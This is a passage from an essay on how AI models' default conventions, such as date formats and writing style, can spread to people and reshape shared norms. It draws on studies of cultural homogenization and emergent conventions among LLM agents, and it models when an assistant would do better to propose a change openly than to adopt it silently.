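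The survey covers matters such as religion and trust, so it is only indirect evidence about how a model would write a business letter. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) tested writing directly in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They asked 118 people from India and the United States to write about culturally specific topics, with or without suggestions from an AI system. The suggestions saved the Americans more time than they saved the Indians, and moved the Indians' writing towards American styles in both how they wrote and what they wrote about.

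Both experiments used models that are now old, but Ballestero and colleagues found that more recent models still give a narrower range of answers than people do when asked for examples with no other goal. The people in that experiment were all in the United States, so a worldwide sample would probably have given even more varied answers.

A default that leans towards one culture is a worse guess for people elsewhere, who have to correct it more often. Telling a model where its partner comes from can improve its guesses, as the Nottingham and Amsterdam questions showed. But an Indian engineer writing to American clients may want American conventions, so the audience is usually a better guide than the writer's nationality.

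### When one default reaches millions of people

A developer who changes a popular model's default date format can confuse a great many offices at once, while a person who introduces an odd format confuses only one. Some of those offices will have payroll programs that can't read the new format. Even if the change is harmless in 99.9% of offices, it still causes trouble in 1,000 out of a million.

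A widely used model can also change the convention itself. In the date-format game, a person should choose the better format, with its payoff of 1.2, once the chance of meeting it is above about 45%. Suppose that people write it 5% of the time, but assistants always do, and that assistants write a share *s* of all files. The chance that the next file uses it is then

*s* + 0.05(1 − *s*),

which passes 45% when assistants write about 43% of the files. From then on, anyone who wants to match should switch, although nobody ever discussed it.

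The same thing can happen with a worse format. If a match on the new format were worth 0.8 and a match on the old one were worth 1, the threshold would be about 56%, and assistants would reach it by writing 53% of the files. People would then be right to adopt a format that is worse for everyone. This is David's story about the keyboard, with a model's default in place of the early accidents.

Models that interact only with each other can also form conventions. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli repeatedly paired language-model agents at random and had each choose a name from a short list. Agents earned points when their names matched and lost points when they didn't. Each agent had access only to its own recent results, but whole groups still settled on a single name.

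The groups often favored particular names, even when individual agents showed no preference at the start. This can happen because an agent can choose evenly between two names on its first turn and still give up one of them more quickly after a failed match. These small differences add up over many meetings. A developer who tests one copy of a model at a time could therefore miss a bias that appears only in a group.

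Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used a different name. When there were enough of these committed agents, the rest of the group switched to their convention. The number needed depended on the model and the names involved. In a 2018 experiment with people by Centola and colleagues, a committed minority of about 25% was enough.

Choosing a name in a game is much simpler than changing how an office works, because people in an office have old files and reasons for their habits. But an assistant with a fixed default behaves like a committed agent, because it keeps writing YYYY-MM-DD however often colleagues write something else. An assistant that follows the conventions in each team's existing files doesn't put this kind of pressure on the team to change.

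### Proposing a change openly

An assistant that has found a better option can suggest it before using it. In the date example, it would build the spreadsheet in DD/MM/YYYY and add a short note that American readers could misread 03/04/2026. It would also offer in the note to convert all the team's files to YYYY-MM-DD on a day the team chooses. If the team agrees, everyone switches together, as the Swedes did.

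The payoffs from the date-format game show how much this helps. With a 5% chance that a colleague switches unprompted, keeping the familiar format is worth 0.95 on average, far more than silently adopting the better one. Suppose the team accepts a proposal with probability *a*, everyone then uses the better format, and reading the proposal costs *r*. Proposing is worth

1.2*a* + 0.95(1 − *a*) − *r*,

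which is better than saying nothing if *r* is below 0.25*a*. If the team has a 30% chance of accepting, the proposal is worthwhile as long as reading it costs less than 0.075. A rejected proposal costs the team only the time it took to read.

The value of *a* falls sharply once the team has said no, so the assistant should record the answer and not raise the matter again soon. It should also propose only changes that would make a real difference.

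Proposing a change can also bring out facts that the assistant lacked. A colleague might reply that the payroll program reads only DD/MM/YYYY, or that an auditor requires it. An assistant that changes the format silently may learn this only when something breaks. Proposing changes matters even more for a model with millions of users, because each team can refuse a proposal for its own reasons, while a silent change makes the same decision for all of them.

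An assistant can change people's conventions even when it is open about its suggestions. The Indian participants in the 2025 writing experiment could see and reject every suggestion, but their writing still became more American. Accepting a suggestion in the middle of a sentence is easier than thinking about it. An assistant leaves people more choice if it gives a reason for its proposal, describes what would change, and keeps the existing convention until someone decides.

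Developers can apply the same principle to a new default by announcing it in advance and letting teams keep the old one. People can then prepare for the change, as Swedes did for four years, instead of discovering it in their files.

An assistant can depart from a convention without proposing it first if nobody has to match the choice and the user can easily undo it, as with the method inside a sorting function. Sometimes there is no time to propose a change. Suppose the familiar date format would make tonight's payroll program pay people on the wrong day, and nobody is available to answer. If the assistant is authorized to prepare the file, it can use the format the program reads correctly. It should keep the original, put a note where the payroll staff will see it first, and leave the team's other files as they are.
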